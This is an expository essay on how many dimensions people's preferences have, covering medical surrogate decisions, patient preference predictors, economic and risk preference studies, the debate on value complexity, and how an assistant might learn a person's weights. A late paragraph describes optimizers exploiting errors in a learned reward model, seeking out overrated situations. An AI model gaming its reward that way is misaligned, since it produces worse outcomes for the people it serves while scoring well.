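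The distinction affects how to interpret the split between idiosyncratic preference and instability. Someone who chooses the family half the time and the strangers half the time will appear purely unstable in a repeated survey, as though they had no view, when they may have two strong ones.

Pairwise choices can also miss a priority that concerns many decisions at once. Suppose a parent wants two children to receive the same amount of help over the years. The next gift should then go to whichever child has had less so far. If a survey describes only the gift and the two children, the parent has no reason to favour either, and the answers to many such questions will split about evenly. A model fitted to those answers would represent the parent as indifferent to who gets what, and might then give everything to the child who values each gift slightly more.

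Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, and prove that a researcher can't detect the most extreme ones from choices about single cases, even if the researcher suspects that they exist. A table of such choices can therefore have a lower rank than the values of the people who made them. They propose asking people to state their priorities directly, and using these statements to interpret the choices. The parent could state the wish for equal treatment in one sentence, but Flanigan and Si haven't yet tested with real people whether a model that starts from such statements predicts better.

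## Medical and financial decisions

The volunteers in the kidney studies chose between strangers, whereas people who choose a treatment or a pension for themselves live with the result and may never face the same choice again. A compact value model would be especially useful for these personal decisions because patients in a coma can't say what they want, but a wrong prediction would also do the most harm there.

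### How stable treatment wishes are

Doctors often ask seriously ill people in advance whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that asked 5,711 patients such questions at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes.

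That figure understates how stable patients' wishes are. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, so studies that asked more often had more chances to find one. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed. Suppose patients' underlying wishes never change, but each patient gives their usual answer only 85% of the time, independently in each round. About 26% would still change their answer at least once over two rounds, and 68% over seven.

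An earlier review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim found that most patients' wishes were stable. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients in that review changed theirs. If 30% of answers change between two occasions, the highest accuracy a personal model could reach is between 70% and 82%, by the same reasoning as for people who compared AI answers twice.

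Some changes in patients' preferences have causes that a model could include. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to move towards more aggressive treatment. A model with fixed user weights would treat such changes as noise, but a model that also included the patient's condition might predict them.

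A wish can also look stable just because most people share it. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of several aims up to three times over 24 weeks. 86% kept the same rating for being comfortable, but only 61% did for extending life. However, 82–89% of people called comfort important each time, so 65% would have looked stable even if everyone had answered at random at those rates. For extending life, which 32–43% called important, only 29% would have. People differ about extending life and most keep their view for months, so knowing the individual should help on this question.

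### Treatments and health states

Whether people want a treatment depends heavily on the condition they expect it to leave them in. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that most people want most treatments if they expect to return to an acceptable state, and decline most if they don't. In one survey they cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. In *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, fewer older people with several illnesses chose life support as death or mental decline became more likely. People also refuse invasive procedures more often than pills.

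One simple explanation would be that each person has a threshold. Consider four outcomes, ordered from best to worst: full recovery, paralysed legs, severe dementia and permanent coma. If everyone accepts treatment down to some point on this list and refuses it below that, only five of the 16 conceivable patterns of answers can occur. One number would then be enough to describe each person's answers, and an assistant could find it with two or three questions.

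But the figures above are averages, and they would look much the same if people ranked the outcomes differently from one another. A single ranking can't fit both someone who dreads dementia more than paralysis and someone who dreads paralysis more. Wishes about invasive treatment might add another dimension. Counting the dimensions would require individual patients' answers about many treatments and outcomes, with some answers hidden for testing. None of these sources reports such a test.

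### What relatives can predict

When a patient can't make a medical decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, who is a relative or someone the patient has named. In most of the United States, the surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates were right 68% of the time.

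Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, in the same review, surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 79% of the time for treatment in their current health and 58% of the time for treatment in dementia. Surrogates were therefore least accurate about the kind of situation in which doctors are most likely to need them.

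Studies differ on whether discussing the patient's wishes improves accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study in which accuracy was 29% higher among pairs who had discussed them. Across the studies in that review, median accuracy was 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

Even when surrogates guess correctly, knowing the patient may have helped them little. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, gives enough detail to compare surrogates with a rule that always predicts the patients' most common answer.

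| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The rule is more accurate than the surrogates for every choice. It has a small advantage because the most common answer was taken from the same patients whose choices it predicts, but surrogates clearly added little. The study also measured agreement beyond chance using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the three choices above and a fourth.

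### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a rule based on the general population could replace the surrogate's guess. Their first version used only the patient's medical situation. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and would otherwise refuse it. When a scenario gave no figures, they went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

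Both figures are about ten points higher than the 68% in the larger review, probably because the researchers could use only scenarios with familiar states such as coma. Although the rule and the surrogates tied, they may have been right about different patients. A surrogate who knows that a patient has unusual wishes may be right where the rule is wrong, so combining the two could be more accurate than using either alone.

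The Patient Preference Predictor would refine this rule with data on groups. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with formally proposing it in 2014. Researchers would survey a large number of people about what treatment they would want in many situations and record facts such as their age, education and religion. When a patient can no longer answer, a program would look up what similar people want in the patient's situation and report, for example, that 90% would refuse treatment.

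Group data can make such a prediction more informative without making it more accurate. Suppose that 85% of one group and 65% of another, equally large, would refuse a ventilator in a permanent coma. A family could learn from the predictor that refusal is more likely in the first group. But the predictor's best guess is refusal for both groups, so it is right 75% of the time, the same as if it had ignored the groups. Group data improves accuracy only when most people in a group would choose differently from most people outside it. In this example, the predictor is wrong about the 25% who want the ventilator. Rid and Wendler's proposed survey would also cover people's attitudes, values and experiences, which might help identify some of them.

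### Predicting from a person's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed using data about the individual instead. They begin with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Her own messages might show that she would want it, even though group data might show that most women like her would refuse it.

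Their predictor would be a language model trained further on text by or about the patient, which could include emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. The training text could also include the patient's answers to questions about treatment, given in advance, or their choices between, for example, a longer life and a more independent one. The developers could give medically relevant text more influence by training on it more times. The model would be designed to predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly they felt about it and how much they wanted their family involved in the decision.

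This wouldn't necessarily be a compact value model, since it might need years of someone's writing and could adjust a very large number of parameters. The version based on a series of choices is closer to one. For either to work, what someone has said about other parts of life would have to predict their treatment preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* concludes that people's life stories aren't a good enough guide to their end-of-life wishes.

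Earp and colleagues had no prototype to test when they made the proposal. Their follow-up, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), describes one that Starke and colleagues have since built using somewhat different machine-learning methods. Its predictions were correct up to 70.6% of the time, which its developers say is as good as or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy.

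That comparison is weak, because surrogates' own accuracy changed by ten points when Shalowitz and colleagues changed the set of scenarios. A better test would compare the prototype's 70.6% with the accuracy of surrogates, and of always guessing the most common answer, for the same patients and questions. Without the comparison to the most common answer, we can't tell whether the 70.6% reflects anything beyond wishes that most people share.

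### Objections to the predictors

Critics of the group version argue that a correct guess isn't enough to respect a patient's autonomy. They think a decision made for someone should rest on reasons that person would have accepted, and few people would refuse antibiotics because others of their age and education do. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly as a reply, since its predictions would draw on the patient's own words and choices. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised version too and proposes another AI system.

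The technical objections concern reliability. Language models can give different predictions when someone rewords a question politely or changes an irrelevant detail, and some critics doubt that they can follow a patient's reasoning at all. Earp and colleagues accept that sensitivity to wording is a problem, but reply that people share it, that better prompting may reduce it in models, and that only experiments can show how the two compare.

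Checking the predictions is harder. A patient in a coma can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have changed their mind. Earp and colleagues point out that surrogates and every other method face the same difficulty, and suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it leaves open whether wishes recorded in health still apply in illness. People's wishes often change with their condition, so a predictor that matched all their earlier answers could still be wrong about the later ones.

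Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they chose what they thought was best for the patient, whatever the patient would have said. Surrogates wanted to decide for themselves how to use a predictor, and some feared that hospitals would use one to deny expensive care.

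### Many economic preferences in the same people

Research on financial decisions comes closer to counting the dimensions of people's preferences. *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) reports 21 measures of economic behaviour, most of which involved real payments, from a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Eight measures concerned behaviour towards other people, such as generosity and willingness to punish, nine concerned risk and uncertainty, three overconfidence and one patience.

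Noise in the answers makes traits look less related than they are. If two traits have a true correlation of $r$, and repeated measurements of each correlate at $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

Measurement noise lowers observed correlations. For example, if two preferences have a true correlation of 0.5, and repeated measurements of each correlate at 0.7, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.35 between them. Chapman and colleagues took many of their measures twice in slightly different forms, which let them estimate the noise and correct for it.

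After this correction, six components accounted for 60% of the variation in the 21 measures. One was generosity, another was overconfidence, and a third combined a taste for punishment with some impatience. The other three involved attitudes to risk or uncertainty, and one of them also included a dislike of inequality. Six components would account for 29% of the variation even if the measures were unrelated, so the structure is real but moderate. The remaining 40% should be mostly stable differences rather than noise. The components left 65% of the variation in patience unexplained, perhaps because it had only one measure and no similar ones to form a component with. The number of components also depends on the rule for counting them, and another common rule gave eight.

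The most surprising split was within attitudes to lotteries. On average, people asked for 91% of a lottery ticket's expected value to sell it but offered only 65% to buy one. The correlation between the two prices was close to zero (−0.11). If each person had a single level of risk aversion, it would be positive, because those who asked for more would also offer more. An assistant that had learned someone's selling price for a gamble would therefore know almost nothing about their buying price.

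*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covered far more people with fewer measures. Its Global Preference Survey asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about six preferences: patience, risk-taking, trust, altruism, willingness to return favours, and willingness to punish unfairness. Preferences varied more within countries than between them. The researchers chose these six preferences in advance, so the number isn't an estimate of how many dimensions exist.

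Falk and colleagues selected the questions using an earlier experiment that checked survey answers against behaviour. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) argues that linking people's self-descriptions to paid choices in this way may not produce reliable measures. The risk research below shows why the link is uncertain.

### Why risk questionnaires agree and paid tasks don't

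In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. Of these, 22 came from questionnaires about their attitudes and 8 from questions about how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things. The other 9 came from behavioural tasks, nearly all of them paid, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

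They fitted a model with one general factor, $R$, and seven specific ones. A person's result on measure $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j R_i + \sum_k \gamma_{jk}F_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is the person's general taste for risk and the $F_{ik}$ cover areas such as health, finance, sport and driving. The model accounted for 31% of the variation, of which $R$ supplied 61%, or about 19% of the total. $R$ was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months among the 109 people who came back, but it had almost nothing to do with the paid tasks.

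The remaining 69% includes noise, unlike the leftover share in *Econographics*. Across all 39 measures, results six months apart had an average correlation of roughly 0.62. If the shortfall from a perfect correlation is instability, it accounts for about 38% of the variation. The factors capture another 31%, and the last 31% is stable but specific to individual measures. On this rough estimate, eight numbers per person capture only half of the stable differences in risk-taking.

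Frey and colleagues also applied a stricter rule for keeping measures, which removed every paid task and left 13 of the 39 measures. The share explained rose to 53%. Keeping only the measures that fit makes people's preferences look simpler, as it does with values questionnaires.

One possible reason for the weak link between questionnaires and tasks is that the tasks are noisy. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 358 risk measures with data from 579,114 people. It estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for attitude questionnaires and 0.25 for tasks. The table applies the correction formula to the average correlations in both studies. The corrected figures are rough, especially where reliability is low.

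| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues: observed | Corrected | Bagaïni and colleagues: observed | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two tasks | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A questionnaire and a task | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.1 or less | 0.26 or less |

Noise could explain much of the disagreement between tasks in the second study, where all the tasks concerned money. It explains less in the first, where the tasks varied more. It does not fully explain the gap between questionnaires and tasks in either study. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures were of the same type explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life explained 11.2%.

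The other possibility is that people have different attitudes to risk in different situations. Someone might climb mountains but keep all their savings in a bank account. The specific factors in Frey and colleagues' work support this, as does the split between buying and selling lotteries, which remained after correction for noise. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that the relationship between risk-taking and abilities such as numeracy varied a great deal from task to task, and that how the tasks presented the options helped to explain this variation. Some tasks may therefore partly measure how people handle numbers.

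This second account can also explain why questionnaires agree with each other. To answer a question like "Are you generally a risk-taking person?", people have to average over much of their lives. As with averaged answers about policy, this cancels out most of what is particular to each decision and leaves the general taste for risk. People's descriptions of themselves could therefore be accurate and consistent but still be a poor guide to any one choice.

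Answers to different questionnaires might also correlate because people like to present a consistent picture of themselves. Frey and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the correlation. In research on impulsivity, people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while task results correlated with those descriptions at about 0.1.

Both noise and specific preferences seem to matter, but an assistant would have to handle them differently. It would overcome noise by asking more questions of the same kind. If someone's attitude to risk differs between health, savings and sport, the assistant has to learn about each one separately. Financial firms often rely on questionnaires to assess how much risk a client will accept. A single score from one of these could be stable for years and still leave out most of what determines a particular investment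 choice.

### Choices with real consequences

None of these studies estimates the rank of people's real medical or financial decisions. The research on surrogates uses mostly hypothetical scenarios, and the paid tasks involve small sums. Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies have tested risk measures against real outcomes, and suggest using share portfolios and hospital visits in future work.

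This gap isn't evidence that real choices have high rank. The best evidence for many dimensions is the stable variation that a few factors fail to explain in surveys and experiments, and that variation may not carry over to decisions with larger stakes. People might think harder about a pension than about a lottery ticket and apply the same few priorities throughout. Or they might attend to more details of their own situation, which would make their choices harder to describe with a few factors.

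Existing records can't easily settle the question. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A factor model of such records might describe doctors' habits better than patients' values. Financial records have a similar problem. If a firm enrols all its staff in the same pension fund and hardly anyone switches, their savings will look alike whatever they think about risk.

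Researchers could avoid some of this by following people who are making real decisions and asking about the alternatives as well as the option they chose. For example, they could ask a patient considering dialysis whether they would still want it if their prognosis were worse, or if there were a treatment that kept them at home. Researchers could then hide some of each patient's answers and test whether a model with a few numbers per patient predicts them better than guessing the majority's choice. They could also repeat some questions to measure how consistently each patient answers, and compare the model's accuracy with that consistency.

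## What an assistant could do with a few numbers per person

Even if further research finds that people differ along only ten dimensions, including in medical and financial decisions, an assistant would need more than ten numbers to act for someone. The numbers describe how the person differs from other people, so they leave out everything people agree on. An assistant using them could also predict nearly all of the person's choices correctly and still get the most important one wrong.

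### What the numbers leave out

The toy table needed only four common scores, one for each option, but the shared component of real human values could be enormously complicated.

The best-known argument that an AI needs a detailed model of human values comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. His *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) concludes that no simple design will work, and that a wise strategy would have AI learn human values in detail.

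Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that human values contain a lot of independent information. The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and they don't obviously reduce to one another. The entry also argues that no simple principle generates all human values, partly by analogy with strings of 1,000 bytes, hardly any of which can be compressed even slightly. The analogy is weak evidence because it concerns strings picked at random, and evolution and culture didn't pick human values at random. The failure of attempts like Jeremy Bentham's to reduce all value to pleasure is better evidence.

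The last part is fragility. If an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes might contain the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the result.

Barnett (*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023) replies that language models have already learned much of this from text. Yudkowsky once illustrated the problem with a person who wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building but doesn't say that she should arrive unhurt. Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, does what people mean in such cases and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Barnett believes MIRI's researchers had expected this ability to be hard to build, so they should now think alignment is easier than they used to.

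Yudkowsky answered that the hard part is getting an AI to prefer what humans would judge good, and that predicting those judgments was never supposed to be the hard part for a superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that a very short program could phone a random stranger and ask what's good, which wouldn't solve alignment either. Others replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

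Most of this dispute is about whether an AI would act on the values it can predict, which doesn't depend on the rank of people's preferences. Both sides accept that an AI can learn to predict ordinary human judgments without anyone writing them all down, and that is the useful point for compact value models. But the stranger on the phone could make those judgments too. They would know that you want your mother out of the building alive and unhurt, though they wouldn't know whether you would want a ventilator after a stroke.

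Low-rank differences between people are compatible with both Yudkowsky's position and Barnett's. Suppose it takes a billion numbers to describe the common scores and ten to describe how each person departs from them. Human value would then be complex, as Yudkowsky thinks, and a language model might learn most of the billion numbers from text, as Barnett's argument suggests. Describing a new person would still take only ten more numbers.

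Yudkowsky believes both that human values are complex and that people differ only slightly. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) argues that complicated mental machinery must be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. If a mechanism needs six genes and each occurs independently in 10% of people, only one person in a million has all six, so natural selection can't build on the combination until the genes are common. He calls the remaining differences a "thin froth of variation" over what people share. Commenters objected that selection can keep several types in a population if each does better when it is rare.

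Even if people differ only a little, their differences could lie along one dimension or ten thousand. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, also defend a universal human nature, but they start from the fact that each person differs genetically from others in tens of thousands of ways. So the argument from evolution supports a large shared component but doesn't settle how many dimensions the differences have.

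A bigger general model does not necessarily predict personal preferences better. Ma and colleagues tested several sizes of the InternLM2 reward model on the benchmark of answers written for one person. The 7-billion-parameter version beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three subjects, by between 3 and 8 percentage points.

### How many answers it takes

If an assistant already has the shared component and the shared basis, it only needs to learn the newcomer's weights. Fixing ten weights to one part in a hundred means picking out one of $100^{10}$ possibilities. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so the assistant needs at least

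$$\log_2 100^{10} \approx 66.4$$

answers, or 67 in practice. Three weights would take at least 20 answers, and twenty weights at least 133. In the experiment on dilemmas and films, each person made 20 choices, which could at best place each of ten weights in one of four ranges.

An assistant could need fewer questions if people aren't spread evenly over the possible weights. If most people have similar weights, it can start from the typical values and ask questions to find out whether a particular person is unusual. Less precise weights may also be enough. At a precision of one part in ten, the minimum falls to 34 questions.

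These minimums assume that every question splits the remaining possibilities in half, which real questions rarely do. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how close one can get to the minimum when finding a person's complete ranking of $n$ items. They assume that the items have known positions in a space of $d$ dimensions and that each person has an ideal point there, as in PAL.

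Each comparison then shows which side of a boundary the ideal point is on. Suppose four answers have lengths of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. Someone who prefers 50 words to 400 must have an ideal length below 225, the halfway point. That one comparison settles three of the six pairs, because the person must also prefer 100 words to 400 (halfway point 250) and 200 words to 400 (halfway point 300).

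Jamieson and Nowak's method adds items one at a time in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers don't already determine the answer. As the region that could contain the ideal point shrinks, fewer new boundaries cut through it. After the method has ranked $k$ items, the chance that it must ask about any given pair involving the next item is proportional to $1/k^2$. On average, it asks at most a constant times $d \log n$ questions in total.

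Sorting 100 items with no known structure takes at least 525 comparisons. If two dimensions determine the ranking, only about 12 million rankings are possible, and the minimum falls to 24. With ten dimensions, the minimum is about 100. In simulations with 100 items and one to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the minimum.

This result depends on choosing the questions well. With two dimensions and pairs picked at random, an assistant would need about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of settling the whole ranking. But an assistant seldom needs a complete ranking. *As you like it* (2018) shows that less selective questions can locate a person approximately, and that the number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many comparisons.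 In the ideal case, where each answer halves the possibilities, halving the error takes only one more comparison per dimension.

### What noise adds

All of these numbers rise when people answer inconsistently. If someone gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, independently each time, Jamieson and Nowak's method can handle this by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. This multiplies the number of questions by about $1/(1-2p)^2$ and by another factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The first factor is 2.8 when $p$ is 20% and 25 when $p$ is 40%.

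An answer that is wrong 20% of the time carries only 0.28 bits of information, so any method would need at least about 240 answers to fix the ten weights, instead of 67. An error rate of 20% is realistic, since it would produce the 68% agreement in the repeated comparisons of AI answers. The questions that best divide the remaining possibilities also often compare options the person likes almost equally, and people answer those least consistently. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) argues that earlier methods ignored noise when choosing what to ask.

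Repeating a question doesn't help if the person gives the same unexpected answer every time. Jamieson and Nowak call this a persistent error and note that no method can then guarantee the exact ranking. To decide between A and B, they instead have the person compare each with several other items, and count a vote for A whenever the person ranks A above the other item and that item above B.

This makes sense if the unexpected answer is a mistake. But it could equally reflect a real preference, which the method would then override. Someone might prefer B to A for a reason that applies to no other pair.

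Jamieson and Nowak also tried the method on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With two dimensions, it used about 15% of the comparisons, or roughly 700 for each ranking, and got 31% of pairs in the wrong order. Positions fitted to all the data still got 23% wrong. So most of the errors came from noise or from differences that two dimensions couldn't represent, and better questions about the same two dimensions wouldn't have removed them.

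### When one mistake outweighs the rest

So far, every wrong prediction has counted the same. Suppose instead that an assistant makes 100 decisions for someone, and that a mistake would do 1 unit of harm on each of 99 of them and 1,000 units on the other one.

| Model | Mistakes | Accuracy | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Five small decisions | 95% | 5 |
| Second | The large decision | 99% | 1,000 |

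The second model is more accurate but causes 200 times as much harm. If each decision were weighted by the harm a mistake would cause, the first model's accuracy would be 99.5% and the second's 9%.

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure to capture idiosyncratic preferences. Suppose 1% of people would refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, and nothing else in the data reflects this belief. A low-rank model would leave the belief out, as it would a rare taste in films, and predict that everyone accepts. That prediction is right for about 99% of people. The model may also be right about 99% of the decisions of a person who would refuse, because the transfusion is only one of them, so neither average would reveal the error.

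None of the evidence so far shows that large decisions are more idiosyncratic than small ones, but ordinary tests would probably miss it if they were. To be 95% confident that a model errs on fewer than 5% of large decisions, a researcher would have to see it get 59 of them right in a row. If one decision in a hundred is large, that means collecting about 5,900 decisions.

An assistant can also make rare errors more common by acting on them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn a reward model from data and then look for the behaviour it scores highest. Suppose the model overrates one kind of situation by a full point, and that situation makes up 1% of the data. The average error is only 0.01, but a system that maximises the score may seek out that situation and get a point less than the model predicted every time.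 Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough average error guarantees good behaviour, but that at any fixed level of error, a large loss remains possible.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry, that the argument that value is fragile gives no threshold below which differences between people's values stop mattering. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happiness in a simulated world, both of which are among Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures. People who want to maximise happiness and people who only want to minimise suffering agree about most everyday choices, but if they could rearrange the universe, the first group would fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

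Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people are really so opposed, and suspects that many would use great power well. An assistant that books trains also has nowhere near the power to rearrange the universe. But the more widely it searches for options, the more likely it is to find one where a difference that hardly affected the person's past choices becomes decisive.

### Acting on the weights

The simplest policy is to infer a person's weights and act on them without asking. It works best for frequent, low-stakes and reversible decisions, such as the tone of an email or the order of a playlist. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1, and the time and annoyance of a question count as a loss of 0.2. If the model is right 90% of the time, acting without asking has an expected loss of only 0.1.

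Incomplete weights can also be more useful than the share of variation they capture suggests. One ideological dimension captured about a quarter of Americans' stable differences on policy. Suppose an assistant is choosing among many options that the average person likes equally, and its weights capture the same share of the variation in how good those options are for a particular person. If the captured and missing parts are independent and follow bell curves, picking the option with the highest predicted score achieves, on average, half the benefit that complete knowledge would bring, because the predicted and true scores correlate at $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 0.5.

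But the per-person weights are useful only if they improve on the shared component. In the LoRe re-test they didn't, so an assistant in that position would do just as well treating everyone the same.

### Asking when it matters

A second policy is to act on the weights by default but ask when a decision is costly or hard to predict. If $q$ is the probability that the model is right, $v$ is the cost of a mistake and $c$ is the cost of a question, the assistant should ask when

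$$(1-q)\,v > c$$

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on each of the same 100 decisions, and each question it asks adds a loss of 0.2. Always acting without asking has an expected loss of about 55. Asking about every decision has a loss of 20, assuming the person answers correctly. Asking only about the large decision has a loss of 0.2, plus an expected loss of 4.95 on the rest, for a total of 5.15.

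The rule also helps with idiosyncratic preferences that the model doesn't capture. In the transfusion example, the model assigns a 99% probability to the person accepting. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10, so the assistant asks anyway. It would skip the question only if the probability were above 99.98%. The policy helps most in cases like this, because a single question replaces a prediction that no reasonable number of user weights could have improved.

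It depends on well-calibrated probabilities, though, and a model can be confidently wrong about someone unlike the people in its data. The assistant also has to recognise which decisions are large. Surgery obviously is, but throwing out an old coat might be too if it belonged to the person's father. An assistant could reduce the risk of misjudging this by asking before it does anything irreversible, even when the decision seems minor.

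Sometimes the person's answer is wrong too. If this happens with probability $r$, asking lowers the expected loss by only $(1-q-r)v$. Many patients change their wishes about treatment, so it may be better to ask again as their condition changes than to rely on one answer. Asking also lets the person make the decision, a benefit the formula leaves out. When they can't answer, as in a coma, the assistant can only report its prediction and how uncertain it is to whoever has to decide.

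### Learning only what the task needs

A third policy is to learn only the preferences that bear on the task, rather than the person's values in general. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test. There are millions of possible prescriptions, but an optician who understands how they vary can find a good one by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, without knowing the patient's views on politics or money.

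This policy can work even if people's values as a whole have very high rank, as long as each task involves only a few dimensions. It also suits areas such as investment, where general traits predict particular choices poorly.

Even for a narrow task, an assistant needs much of the shared component of human preferences. In a discussion under Arbital's entry, one contributor asks how to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars. An ordinary assistant that learns only which colour someone likes still needs to know not to paint the windscreen. Language models may supply most of this background knowledge, which is one reason the policy looks more practical now than when the entry was written.

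The relevant preferences are clear for an eye test but harder to identify for a will, which can involve religion, old quarrels and a promise that only one child knows about. The assistant could begin with an open question about what the person wants the will to achieve, then use comparisons to settle the details.

Fitting new weights for each task also takes more answers. Ten tasks with three weights each would need at least 200 answers, compared with 67 for ten weights that served all the tasks. Whether weights can be reused seems to depend on the subject. Raters' positions in Community Notes carried over to topics left out of the fit, whereas attitudes to risk differ between health, savings and sport. An assistant could test this for each person by using their weights from one task to predict their first few choices in the next. It would reuse the weights only if they predicted those choices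 better than the shared component did.
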